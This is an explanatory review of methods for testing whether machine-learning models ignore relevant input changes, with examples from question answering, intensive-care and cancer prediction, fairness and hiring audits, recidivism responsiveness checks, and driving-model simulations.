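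A search's success rate is also a poor measure of how often a model misses a change. Suppose a model wrongly keeps its answer after 1% of the possible edits to each question. Testing one random edit per question would reveal the fault in 1% of questions, testing 32 would reveal it in 28%, and testing 256 would reveal it in 92%. Welbl and colleagues showed that BERT misses at least one edit to many questions, but estimating the share of edits it misses would require testing a random sample of them.

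Edits found on one model can be a weak test of another. Only 17.5% of the edited questions found for RoBERTa also raised BERT's confidence in its original answer. With the same budget, the search using names succeeded on 34.5% of questions for RoBERTa and 54.7% for BERT.

Welbl and colleagues tried two defences, which both add edited questions to the training data with "no answer" as the correct output. One makes the edits at random, and the other searches for edits that the current model misses. The random edits worked better, reducing the search's success rate from 54.7% to 18.9%, while the searched edits reduced it to 28.3%. Both defences also worked against names that had not appeared in the training edits.

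Overall accuracy stayed at about 73%, but the random edits lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 70.1% to 66.1% and raised it on unanswerable ones from 76.0% to 80.7%. Some of the improvement may come from the model giving "no answer" more often. Another experiment suggests the model also learned to use more of the question. The researchers trained a model on paragraphs with only one possible answer of the right type, such as a single date, and tested it on paragraphs with several. Adding edited questions raised accuracy on dates from 48.9% to 58.4%, and saying "no answer" more often would not have helped there.

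The same idea works for translation, where testers may have no correct output to compare with. *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024) describes an earlier method, PatInv, that replaces a word with one of a different meaning or deletes a meaningful phrase. If the translation stays exactly the same, the tester treats it as a suspected error.

### Test patients with dangerous readings

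Pias and colleagues generated their intensive-care cases from five starting patients. For each patient, they moved each vital sign through its recorded range one unit at a time, with some random variation over the 48 hours. They also changed two or six vital signs together. This produced 176,525 cases, which cover many readings but very few kinds of patient.

The models for predicting death in hospital missed 66% of the injuries in the synthetic cases, according to the study's summary. The results for three of the models varied widely:

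| Model | Detected with one dangerous vital sign | Detected with several |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% |
| LSTM, a neural network for data over time | 37.8% | 45.7% |
| LSTM that first processes each vital sign separately | 22.4% | 69.3% |

The last network was the worst at detecting a single dangerous vital sign and the best at detecting several. Changing one reading in an otherwise healthy patient can therefore underestimate how strongly a model would respond when several readings deteriorate together. Logistic regression had the opposite problem. It gives each measurement a fixed weight, and most of its weights were negative, so raising several readings at once tended to lower the predicted risk.

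The researchers also generated 12 cases by *gradient ascent*. They started from healthy patients and repeatedly changed the readings in the direction that most increased the LSTM's error. Two doctors confirmed that all 12 cases were high-risk. The LSTM detected 8 of them, and the other two models each detected 4.

This method is poorly suited to finding missing dependencies. The starting patients had survived, so increasing the LSTM's error meant increasing its predicted risk of death. The search therefore changed the readings the LSTM responded to most, and would leave alone any it ignored. A search for missed changes has to make a patient sicker while keeping the predicted risk low.

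Pias and colleagues found similar faults in models that predict whether a cancer patient will survive for five years. The breast cancer model raised no alert for any tumour size, although its predicted chance of survival fell somewhat. It raised alerts for 66% of cases with cancer in the lymph nodes, and for at least 90% when tumour size, lymph nodes and grade were all severe. The lung cancer model did better, raising alerts for 80% of the tumour-size cases and 93% of the lymph-node cases.

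Some of the failures in breast cancer depend on questionable labels. The researchers changed the cancer's grade in the records of 21,723 survivors and counted the model as wrong unless it predicted death for grades 2 to 4. It did so for only 7.4% at grade 3 and 6.7% at grade 4. But in the real data, 81% of patients with grade 3 cancer and 79% with grade 4 survived, so predicting survival for most of these patients is reasonable. A fairer test would check whether the predicted chance of survival falls as the grade rises, and by about as much as the survival rate does in real patients.

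Generating extra examples of deaths and giving deaths more weight, two common remedies when the training data contains few of them, made little difference. Pias and colleagues instead propose building medical knowledge into the system, for example with rules that catch obviously dangerous readings before the model makes a prediction. They also suggest detecting patients unlike those in the training data and using language models as a filter. They didn't test any of these proposals. Rules would protect patients from the most obvious failures, but the model would remain insensitive to any danger the rules didn't cover.

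### When the correct answer has not changed

Language models can write more natural edits than a program that swaps words, but the share of valid edits varies greatly between tasks. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used five open models and two prompting methods to write edits meant to change the correct label. Ninety people then labelled samples of the edits.

| Task | Edits that changed the correct label |
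|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 100% |
| The topic of a news article | 62–87% |
| Whether a film review is positive or negative | 42–73% |

In *DISCO* (2022), an older study of sentence pairs, edits made with GPT-3 produced the intended label more often on average than edits written by people, though less often when the second sentence was supposed to contradict the first. Only a quarter of the clinical edits in *Beyond Accuracy* were valid, so a tester can't assume a rate measured on one task will hold for another. Edits used to test image models need the same checks, and Vo and colleagues had people inspect every altered picture.

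Language models are not yet a good substitute for people in checking the edits. Wang and colleagues compared 15 language-model judges with people, and even the best judge's acceptance rate differed from people's by an average of 23 percentage points. The judges accepted too many edits on some tasks and too few on others, so a fixed correction would not help. People are an imperfect standard too, since they agreed with one another only moderately (0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

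Some methods use a classifier's response to decide when an edit is good enough. *iFlip* (2026) has a language model repeatedly revise its edits, using feedback, to change a classifier's prediction. People rated the results much more highly than those of two earlier methods, which often changed only some mentions of a name. But if the classifier is also the model under test, this procedure hides cases where the model ignores something it should use. When an edit changes the correct answer but not the classifier's prediction, the tester has found an error, but the procedure treats the edit as a failure and revises it.

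Searching for unchanged outputs has the opposite bias, because it collects invalid edits. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 edits, of which 950 change the correct answer and 50 are invalid because they don't. A good model misses 2% of the real changes, which is 19 errors, and correctly keeps its answer after the 50 invalid edits. The search reports 69 failures, but 50 of them are not errors. People need to check the reported failures rather than a random sample of all the edits, which would show that about 95% are valid and miss the problem. If the model missed half of the real changes, the same 50 invalid edits would make up only about 10% of the reported failures, so an unchecked failure rate is less trustworthy for a better model.

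## Fairness tests where the answer should differ between people

Fairness tests usually rely on answer-preserving edits. The tester changes a person's race, sex or religion, leaves everything else alone, and counts any change in the output as a fault. This finds spurious dependencies, but it can't detect when a model ignores something relevant about a person, and it penalises a model for responding to a group difference that matters.

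Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, applied such a test to classifiers of toxic internet comments. An ordinary classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. Their test requires that swapping one identity word for another changes the output by no more than a small amount ε:

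|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

Replacing every identity word with the same placeholder guarantees that a classifier passes the fairness test. But the classifier then can't tell "That's so gay" from "That's so straight", and only the first is a common insult. Garg and colleagues call such pairs *asymmetric counterfactuals* and say that fairness should not require equal outputs for them. They had no reliable way to remove these pairs, so they concentrated on non-toxic comments, where they expected fewer asymmetric pairs.

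### Changing a word and changing a person

A person's group can affect many other facts in their record, and a word swap leaves all of those as they were. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, require the prediction to stay the same when the group changes along with everything that follows from it:

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

A is the protected attribute, X is the person's other recorded features, and Ŷ is the prediction. The notation A←a′ means setting A to a′ and recalculating whatever depends on it. The equation must hold for every outcome y and every possible value a′. To check it, the tester infers the person's unrecorded background factors from their record, changes A, and recalculates the rest of the record and the prediction.

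Their example is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one group also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver's taste for red equals their aggressiveness, plus 2 points if they belong to that group. A member with an aggressiveness of 3 has a taste of 5, but would have had a taste of 3 outside the group. An insurer that bases its price on taste alone passes the word swap, yet it overcharges this driver for being a member. An insurer that subtracts 2 points for members charges the driver for an aggressiveness of 3 whether or not they belong to the group. It fails the word swap, because changing the record from member to non-member while holding taste at 5 raises the price.

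| The insurer's rule | Change only the recorded group | Change the group and its effects |
|---|---|---|
| Price by taste for red | Passes | Fails |
| Price by taste for red, corrected for group | Fails | Passes |
| Charge everyone the same | Passes | Passes |

The last rule passes both tests even though it ignores everything about the driver, including how dangerously they drive. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not account for how good a predictor is. They propose choosing the most accurate predictor that satisfies it, which would rule out the flat price in this example.

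The fuller test needs a causal model that specifies which facts depend on group membership, and two testers with different causal models can reach different verdicts. Garg and colleagues also note that some social scientists doubt whether it makes sense to imagine changing a person's race together with everything associated with it. A word swap avoids that problem because it changes only a text, but it tests only whether the output depends on the swapped words.

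### Questions that call for different treatment

A test for missing dependencies needs cases where the correct answer depends on the group. For *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Wang, Phan and colleagues built eight benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The model should distinguish between two groups in half of the questions and treat them alike in the other half.

In one legal question, a clothing shop bans head coverings, and the model must say which headwear the shop could forbid a job applicant to wear. US law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice, so the shop could forbid a baseball cap but not a hijab, and a model that treats the two alike is wrong.

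Two metrics summarise the results. Among the 1,000 questions that call for different treatment, let A be the number for which the model picks the right group, B the number for which it picks the wrong one, and C the number for which it answers that the groups are equal. Among the other 1,000, let D and E be the numbers for which it wrongly picks the first or second group. Then

DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

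CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

DiffAware is the share of real differences that the model gets right, and CtxtAware falls when the model picks a group but should have answered "equal". Random guessing scores a third on both. A model that always answers "equal" has a DiffAware of 0, and its CtxtAware is undefined because it never picks a group. A model that always picks a group, and picks the right one whenever there is one, scores 1 on DiffAware and 0.5 on CtxtAware. A CtxtAware of 0.5 is therefore above chance but doesn't show that a model can tell when to pick a group and when to answer "equal".

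Wang and colleagues also reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded a model for ignoring group differences. Only three both required the model to recognise differences and specified whether the question was about facts or values.

They tested ten models between September and December 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o had the best fairness scores on two popular earlier benchmarks, at least 0.95 out of 1, but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models, as measured by a general knowledge test, had higher CtxtAware scores, but capability had no clear relationship with DiffAware.

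Wang and colleagues tried four prompts meant to reduce bias on three of the larger models, and DiffAware scores fell in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation switched to answering that neither sex was. Scores fell more on questions about values. At least one of the prompts tells the model that it is illegal to consider any protected characteristic, so part of the fall comes from following a bad instruction.

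Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with a milder prompt and a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* They asked the model whether particular occupations should make more effort to recruit from particular groups. When they told it to make sure its answer was unbiased and did not rely on stereotypes, its DiffAware score fell from 76.8% to 4.8%, because it answered "equal" almost every time. Their scores imply that it then answered all 1,000 equal-treatment questions correctly, up from about 440, but only 48 of the 1,000 that called for different treatment.

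### Missing awareness or a simpler rule

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model with a low DiffAware score may recognise the difference between people but fall back on the easier rule of treating everyone alike, because it has to work out in a single step both whether the difference matters and what follows from it. They dispute the usual explanation that such models lack the awareness.

To test this, they split the task into two steps. The model first reads two principles of justice from the philosopher John Rawls, one about equal liberty and one about helping the least advantaged, and labels the question "liberty" or "difference". Then it answers the question. They tried this on ten models and the four benchmarks about values. The two-step method had the highest DiffAware in 28 of 40 model-benchmark pairs, even when compared with a method that gave the model two solved examples from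 the same benchmark.

DiffAware counts only half of the questions, however. Averaging their detailed results over the ten models gives a more mixed picture:

| Benchmark | DiffAware, one step | DiffAware, two steps | Overall accuracy, one step | Overall accuracy, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 33% | 52% | 29% | 40% |
| Harmful phrases | 24% | 53% | 60% | 72% |
| Affirmative action | 57% | 85% | 55% | 55% |
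| Cultural appropriation | 43% | 54% | 65% | 64% |

On the first two benchmarks, the models improved overall. On the other two, they gained correct answers where groups should be treated differently but lost about as many where groups should be treated equally. With the two-step method, Qwen2.5-14B scored 86.6% on DiffAware for affirmative action but only 50% overall. It wrongly picked a group in 86.6% of the equal-treatment questions, so it had replaced one simple rule with another. GLM-5.1, however, improved on this benchmark, from 55% to 71% overall.

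Zhang and colleagues report this drawback. They also found that, on average, nine of the ten models gave more than 80% of a benchmark's questions the same label in the first step. When the researchers supplied the correct labels for affirmative action, average accuracy rose to about 77%. The models could often act on the distinction when given it but were poor at drawing it themselves, which fits the older explanation better than the new one.

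On the first two benchmarks, supplying the wrong label lowered average accuracy by only two or three points compared with supplying the right one, so the gains can't depend much on whether the model draws the distinction correctly.

The one-step scores on harmful assumptions are also hard to reconcile with a default rule of equality, because they imply that four of the ten models did not choose "equal" in any of the 1,000 questions where it was correct.

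In seven open models, Zhang and colleagues also found the artificial neurons whose activity changed most when they switched the label, and turned those neurons off. Turning off the neurons linked to "difference" lowered DiffAware by 14 points, and turning off those linked to "liberty" lowered accuracy on equal-treatment questions by 20 points. Turning off random neurons had little effect. This shows that the neurons help the models act on the label, but not that the models would recognise a relevant difference without a label.

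The evidence supports part of the reply. A low DiffAware score does not prove that a model lacks information about group differences, because changing the prompt can raise the score a great deal. But the score is easy to raise, and most of these models still couldn't reliably distinguish cases where a group difference should affect the answer from cases where it shouldn't.

### Facts and values

Wang and colleagues separate *descriptive* questions, which have a factual answer, from *normative* ones, whose answer depends on values. Four of their benchmarks are descriptive and cover religion by country, the make-up of occupations, US law and asylum claims. The other four, listed in the table above, are normative.

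A group-blind answer to a factual question can be wrong. For example, the US military draft applies to men and not women, so a model that says otherwise to avoid bias has made a factual error. But a low score on these questions may reflect missing knowledge rather than a refusal to distinguish groups, which is why Zhang and colleagues left them out.

On a question of values, a benchmark's answer key reflects a particular position. The affirmative action benchmark tests whether a model recommends a greater effort to recruit Black or white Americans into an occupation, and the answer key favours Black Americans where they are underrepresented. An answer of "no additional effort for either group" may result from ignorance of the underrepresentation, or it may reflect the widely held view that employers should not favour any group. A tester could separate the two by first asking the model which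 group is underrepresented. If it answers correctly and still recommends no extra effort, the disagreement is over policy rather than a missed fact.

Group-blind treatment is a reasonable goal in many decisions because it is easy to check and doesn't require anyone to decide which differences count. Wang and colleagues accept that treating groups differently in the wrong situation is unfair discrimination and can make group differences seem fixed. They also note that recent US legal trends favour group-blind treatment.

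They object to it as a general rule, arguing that it ignores the effects of past discrimination and can lead to worse decisions. They cite evidence from medicine that models that ignore race can be worse at correcting for racial disparities. They also argue that some false assumptions do more harm than others. For example, wrongly calling a Muslim a terrorist reinforces a stereotype, while wrongly calling an atheist one does not. This difference could matter to a moderator deciding which comment to review first.

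These arguments support different rules for different tasks. A lender can reasonably require that an applicant's religion never affects a loan decision, while a legal assistant has to account for religion when it affects an employer's duties. Wang and colleagues advise users to choose the benchmarks that suit their purpose and not to average across all eight.

### When qualifications count for less

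A model can also treat people unfairly by ignoring their individual merits. Testing for this means changing a person's qualifications as well as their group.

The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan did this with human employers in 2001 and 2002. They answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés, assigning names at random. Résumés with white-sounding names led to a callback 9.65% of the time, and those with Black-sounding names 6.45%. Half of the résumés were stronger, with features such as more experience, fewer gaps in employment or extra skills:

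| Names on the résumés | Callbacks, weaker résumés | Callbacks, stronger résumés | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-sounding | 8.50% | 10.79% | 2.29 points |
| Black-sounding | 6.19% | 6.70% | 0.51 points |

A better résumé seems to have helped applicants with Black-sounding names much less. Their gain was not statistically significant, but that alone doesn't show that employers ignored their qualifications. The relevant comparison is between the two gains, which differ by 1.78 points. If the callbacks were independent, a 95% interval for that difference runs from about −1.3 to +4.8 points, so the true gains could be equal.

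The economists also used part of the data to work out which résumé features predicted callbacks, then ranked the remaining résumés by those features. By this ranking, a stronger résumé raised callbacks by 6.4 percentage points for white-sounding names and 3.2 for Black-sounding names. The gain for Black-sounding names was statistically significant, so employers responded to these applicants' qualifications. They probably responded less than for white-sounding names, though even this difference could be due to chance (an interval of about −0.7 to +7.0 points).

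Many audits of language models vary only the name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compares 24,024 pairs of profiles with the same education and employment history, using names partly from the older experiment. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) covers hiring, lending and medical triage in a similar way. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that none of that audit's 36 planned comparisons between names remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Whether or not an audit finds a gap between names, it doesn't show whether the model takes applicants' abilities into account.

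*Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) tested 13 versions of eight free chatbots, first with different names on the same résumés and then with résumés submitted for the wrong job. Grok 3 appeared neutral on two of the three résumés, giving every group of names the same average score as a version with no name. But for a job as a human resources manager, it gave 92 to a human resources specialist, 92 to a bank's call-centre manager and 89 to a finance manager. GPT-4o gave them 83, 61 and 24.

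Webster calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality". Grok 3 still showed some sensitivity. All 13 versions gave significantly different scores to the strong, middling and weak candidates for their own target jobs, and Grok 3 scored the weak candidate slightly lower when the résumé had a name.

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) varied qualifications more precisely. For each of 14 jobs in India, they started with a résumé that had all the required qualifications, then removed up to three of those or added up to three that the employer preferred but did not require. Four open models assessed the resulting 210 résumés, 20 times each.

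For a software job, MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score from 72.0 to 59.5 when three required qualifications were missing. But when asked only whether to shortlist the candidate, it shortlisted them every time. The missing qualifications affected the score too little to change the decision, as with the intensive-care network that raised its risk estimate without triggering a warning. Across all the jobs, a score of 53 best separated the résumés that MiniMax-M3 shortlisted from those it rejected, and 59.5 is still above that.

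When Roy and colleagues asked the models directly whether each qualification was present, MiniMax-M3 detected only 26% of the missing qualifications, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87%. An employer who uses one of these models to enforce minimum requirements could therefore shortlist people who don't meet them. The labels are also imperfect, since 15 experts agreed with the intended order of the résumés 81% of the time on average.

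The researchers also added Indian names to the résumés and compared surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes with other surnames. They found no significant difference overall, but some individual results differed widely. For example, GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" and "Pooja Duraisamy" 85 each for the same complete résumé, but 55 and 78 respectively when two qualifications were missing.

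If that pattern were general, missing qualifications would count more heavily against one group. But Roy and colleagues chose these cases after seeing the results, and in another pair the model Nemotron-3-Ultra favoured the name from the disadvantaged category by 23 points. Some of the variation may be unrelated to caste, since even a paraphrase can change a model's answer. A better test would compare the average fall in score for each group, as with the gains in the older experiment.

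### Whether anything would change a person's prediction

A model may use a feature for most people and still give some of them a result that it cannot change. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, test for this one person at a time. The tester specifies which parts of a person's record can change, by how much, and which other parts would change as a result. A computer then draws random records within those limits and runs the model on each. The person's *responsiveness* is the probability of reaching the desired prediction:

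ρ(x) = P(f(x′) is the desired prediction)

Here x is the person's current record and x′ is a random record the person could reach. Influence, by contrast, averages over everyone and counts any change in the output.

The sample size calculation is the same as for influence. To show with 95% confidence that responsiveness is below 1%, the tester must check at least 299 records and find that none gives the desired prediction.

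Cheon and colleagues tried this on data about 29,400 people released from prison in New York State. They trained models to predict who would be arrested again within three years, using 14 features such as age, past arrests and participation in prison programmes. The test asks whether a person whom the model predicts to reoffend could get a different prediction with a better record:

1. Allow the number of past arrests to fall as far as zero, and participation in programmes to increase.
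2. Keep the record consistent, so that a person with no past arrests also has no past felonies.
3. Hold age, other demographic features and details of the sentence fixed.
4. Draw random records within these limits, and call the prediction fixed if responsiveness is below 1% with 95% confidence.

The predictions were fixed for 5,084 people. The paper gives this as 17.3% of those predicted to reoffend, but that number is 17.3% of the whole dataset, so the share among people predicted to reoffend is probably higher. To find the cause, the researchers let one fixed feature vary at a time. Age at release and a record of drug abuse made the most difference, so for these people those two features largely outweighed criminal history.

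An accuracy test would not reveal this, and experts can miss it too. Cheon and colleagues cite a risk score from Pennsylvania that predicted every man under 21 would reoffend, whatever his criminal record. Outside reviewers audited the score periodically and didn't notice the problem, even though the score was simple.

A prediction that counts as fixed under this test might still change for a record that was not drawn. For someone with many past arrests, a completely clean record is only one of many possible records, and a few hundred random draws may never include it. The tester should also try the most favourable record directly, which they can calculate exactly for a logistic regression.

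The result also depends on which changes the tester allows. Nobody can erase their past arrests, so the test in this case measures whether the model uses criminal history, not what a person could do to improve their prediction. In lending, the same method can show what an applicant could do if the tester allows only changes the applicant could make, such as paying off a debt. Cheon and colleagues recommend repeating the test under several plausible sets of limits, since a prediction that stays fixed under all of them is much stronger evidence than one that stays fixed under a single set.

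Whether a fixed prediction is a fault depends on the standard. If young people are much more likely to be arrested again, a model that gives age a large weight may be accurate. But a court could hold that no one's age should make their record irrelevant. By that standard, the model has a missing dependency for thousands of people, even if it uses criminal history for everyone else.

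## Edited and simulated road scenes

A driving model usually outputs a path, a list of positions for the car over the next few seconds. To test whether the model uses some part of a scene, a tester adds, removes or alters a road user or signal, runs the model again, and compares the new path with the one the change requires. For example, if a pedestrian now stands in the lane, the path should end before reaching the pedestrian.

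Almost any edit moves a planned path slightly, so a flip rate is of little use here. Testers measure distances instead, most often with the average displacement error:

ADE = (1/T) Σₜ ‖pₜ − rₜ‖

Here pₜ is the planned position at time step t, rₜ is the position on a reference path at that time, and T is the number of steps.

In *What-If Motion Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Khandelwal, Qi and colleagues (2020) made early edits of this kind. Their model forecasts a vehicle's movement from a map and the recent positions of nearby road users. When they replaced the moving car ahead with a stopped one, the vehicle's forecast final speed fell from 10.3 to 3.3 metres per second. In a second scene, they blocked a right turn with a stopped car, and the model no longer forecast that turn. These two examples show that the model can respond to a stopped car, but not how often it does.

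### Replay and closed-loop simulation

In a *replay* test, also called open-loop, the model plans a path from recorded data, and the next input comes from the recording whatever path the model planned. In *closed-loop simulation*, the simulator moves the car along the planned path and computes what the car's sensors would detect there, and the model uses that to plan again.

Replay can make a model look worse or better than it is. A model whose first plan runs into an obstacle might still brake a moment later, so replay can count a failure that would not have happened. A model can also score well in replay by continuing the car's recent motion, as planners without cameras did on nuScenes. Newer replay tests only partly fix these problems. According to *LaWanle* (2026), the second version of NAVSIM adds views rendered in advance near the human driver's path, but a model still never receives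 a view that its own plan produced.

Gains in replay may not carry over to closed-loop driving. Theocharous and Caesar (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, inserted dangerous road users into reconstructed recordings and trained two planners on the edited scenes. One planner, UniAD, improved substantially in replay but only modestly in closed loop.

### Deleting road users from recordings

In their 2022 replay benchmark, Roelofs and colleagues tested models that forecast a self-driving car's path from a map and the positions of other road users. Five people labelled each 20-second recording, marking every road user whose presence would influence a human driver. A road user counted as relevant if at least one labeller marked it, and 24% of the relevant ones were marked by only one labeller. On average, 13% of the road users in a scene were relevant.

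The researchers made four edited versions of the scenes. Each model predicted six possible paths, and its error was the ADE of the path closest to the one the car took. The table averages the results over six models, except for the last column, which covers only the MultiPath++ model.

| Road users deleted | Average size of the change in error | Average change in error | Forecasts that improved |
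|---|---|---|---|
| All relevant ones | 14.5 cm | +4.2 cm | 42.7% |
| All irrelevant ones | 13.1 cm | +2.1 cm | 43.0% |
| As many irrelevant ones as there are relevant ones | 5.1 cm | +0.3 cm | 49.6% |
| All stationary ones | 8.9 cm | 0.0 cm | 51.0% |

The paper's main finding concerns spurious dependencies. Deleting all the irrelevant road users changed the models' errors by 25–38% of their original size.

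Only the first row bears on missing dependencies. Deleting the relevant road users changed the error nearly three times as much as deleting the same number of irrelevant ones, so the models do not ignore the relevant ones entirely. Deleting all of them at once also reveals responses that deleting them one at a time could miss, as when two pedestrians block the same path.

But the benchmark can't show whether the models respond enough, because nobody knows how the car would have driven without those road users. Forecasts are still compared with the path it took when they were there. Suppose the car waited for a cyclist, and the tester deletes the cyclist. A model that uses the cyclist should now forecast that the car drives on, which is the better response but increases its error. If a model ignores the cyclist, its error stays the same because its forecast doesn't change.

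This makes an improved forecast hard to interpret. The model may have overreacted to the cyclist in the original scene. The deleted road user may never have affected the car's path, since the labellers were told to include doubtful cases, or the deletion may have shifted the forecast more or less at random. Random shifts probably explain many of the improvements, because forecasts improved about as often when the irrelevant road users were deleted.

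Roelofs and colleagues also compared the forecasts before and after each deletion directly, without using the recorded path. The forecasts of a model called Wayformer changed least when they deleted irrelevant road users. This may not be a strength, because its forecasts also changed least when they deleted relevant ones, so the model may simply be less sensitive to other road users. The measure uses only the smallest distance between any of the six paths before the deletion and any of the six after it, so one unchanged path can hide large changes in the other five.

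### Describing a change in words

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, supply what the older benchmark lacked, a reference path for each altered scene. They start with nuScenes recordings and divide the visible objects into three types:

- An *active* object affects the car now. If it had been absent for the past two seconds, the car's current speed, acceleration or change of heading would be different.
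- A *dormant* object does not affect the car now, but could do so after a single physically possible change within half a second.
- A *distractor* is neither active nor dormant.

Suppose a car is driving through a green light while a pedestrian stands beside the crossing and another car is parked at the roadside. The light is active, the pedestrian is dormant and the parked car is a distractor. Deleting either the pedestrian or the parked car should leave the moving car's path unchanged, so a deletion test can't distinguish them. The tester has to move the pedestrian into the road to find out whether a model would respond to the pedestrian.

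The benchmark has 7,285 questions, such as whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red. Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving models and three general vision-language models. The best, the general model Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% correctly. Random guessing would average 45.8%, and four models scored lower than that. A driving model called Orion got every multiple-choice question wrong, probably because the scoring program could not read the format of its answers.

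For 1,000 questions where the change should alter the car's behaviour, the researchers also asked for a path. Of these, 209 concern the next three seconds and 791 concern how the car would have driven over a past period of about two seconds. The table shows five of the driving models. Its path errors for the altered scenes cover only the 209 forward-looking questions, while the last two columns cover both kinds.

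| Model | Questions answered correctly | Path error, original scene | Path error, altered scene | Path stayed the same | Path changed as required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiseAD | 39.4% | 2.91 m | 1.97 m | 17.5% | 48.7% |
| UniDrive-VLA | 54.9% | 0.68 m | 2.90 m | 42.0% | 20.1% |
| ImpromptuVLA | 69.3% | 1.27 m | 5.69 m | 23.0% | 15.0% |
| RecogDrive | 54.3% | 1.19 m | 4.30 m | 89.0% | 3.9% |
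| Orion | 57.3% | 8.10 m | 7.88 m | 98.7% | 0.0% |

Chembu and colleagues conclude that most models either keep their original path or overreact. Orion and RecogDrive gave almost the same path in the altered scene as in the original in most cases, which is direct evidence of unchanged paths. The evidence for overreaction is weaker. It rests on the ratio of the error in the altered scene to the error in the original, which is 4.5 for ImpromptuVLA and 4.3 for UniDrive-VLA.

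A model that doesn't react at all can have an equally high ratio, because keeping a path that was accurate in the original scene produces a large error when the change requires a very different one. RecogDrive has a ratio of 3.6 even though it kept its path in 89% of cases. Its error of 4.30 metres is roughly what results from not reacting. ImpromptuVLA's error is larger, which suggests overreaction, but UniDrive-VLA's is smaller.

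A more serious problem is that the researchers described the change only in words, while the camera images still showed the original scene. If the text describes a red light and the images show a green one, the model has conflicting information, and relying on the cameras is not clearly a mistake. An unchanged path is therefore good evidence that the text has little influence on the model's driving, but it is poor evidence that the model would ignore a real red light.

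### Why correct answers are not enough

Chembu and colleagues found almost no correlation (r = −0.1) between a driving model's path error and its accuracy on questions about what matters in a scene. Asking these questions would be much less work than building altered scenes, but a good score is a poor guide to how well the model drives.

That figure is weak evidence by itself, because with 13 models a 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to +0.5, and because the path errors come from the original scenes. Errors in the altered scenes are more relevant. The published averages for the 209 forward-looking cases give a correlation of about +0.3, so models with better answers tended to have somewhat larger errors, though this could also be chance. WiseAD changed its path correctly most often, yet answered fewer questions correctly than random guessing would.

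Even a strong correlation across models would not show that any one model's answers guide its driving. Showing that requires changing the model's reasoning and seeing whether the path changes. Chembu and colleagues tested this in a scene where the car accelerates through a green light. They replaced the written reasoning of Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model from NVIDIA, with five conflicting accounts, including one in which the light had turned red and the car had to brake immediately. The planned path did not change. Another model, OpenREAD, changed its path only when they also hid the camera images. This was a single scene, but a separate study suggests the same.

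In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo-1.5 with a stopped car 8 metres ahead. When they turned the car across the lane instead of along it, the share of the model's written reasoning that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the distance the model planned to travel changed by only 0.41 metres.

A driving model can describe a hazard correctly and still plan to drive into it. A model that brakes correctly may also fail a question about the hazard because of the question's format. Testing whether a model acts on a hazard therefore requires checking the path it plans.

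### Putting a hazard in the road

Cercola and colleagues also tested Alpamayo-1.5 in closed loop, using simulated scenes reconstructed from real recordings. They placed a stationary car 40 metres ahead in the model's lane in 24 scenes and ran each scene with and without it. Adding the car raised the rate of frontal collisions from about one in four runs to about four in five. Without the control runs, the researchers would have blamed the added car for every crash. The model could still have avoided the car from 8 to 24 metres away by braking gently, at 0.35 to 1.4 metres per second squared.

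An inserted car may look unnatural, so a second test used cars that were already in the scene. In 38 scenes, the car ahead either continued as recorded or stopped. In 24 of these, the model had to brake to avoid a collision. It slowed by about 2 metres per second but still hit the stopped car in 13 of the 24. It never hit the car that kept moving.

Such a failure may occur because the model doesn't detect the hazard, can't produce a path that stops in time, or detects the hazard but gives it too little weight. Cercola and colleagues found evidence for the third explanation. A simple classifier could tell almost without error whether an obstacle was present from the model's internal processing of the images. When they used the obstacle's exact position to steer the path generator away from it, without retraining the model, the collisions in the 24 scenes disappeared. The planned distance depended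 mainly on the car's own recent speed. Removing that information changed the distance roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did.

Replaying ordinary recordings would hardly have revealed the problem. In 273 recorded moments with a stationary object ahead, only 2.5% of the planned paths touched it, compared with 58.1% in simulated scenes with an obstacle in the lane. Most of the recorded objects were cars parked at the kerb, which the model could pass without braking. Human drivers usually avoid situations where they must brake for a stationary object, so recordings contain few of them.

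In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) ran a broader test of seven models in CARLA, a driving simulator. They built 100 pairs of routes, with each pair matched for location and traffic. One route in each pair has a familiar situation and the other an unfamiliar version, such as an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian. The models' success rates were on average 22.8% lower, in relative terms, on the unfamiliar routes.

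Many of these pairs require the same response on both routes, because the car should stop for the animal as well as the pedestrian. They therefore test whether a model's response extends to new kinds of hazard. A model that brakes for pedestrians but drives into animals has not learned to brake for obstacles in general.

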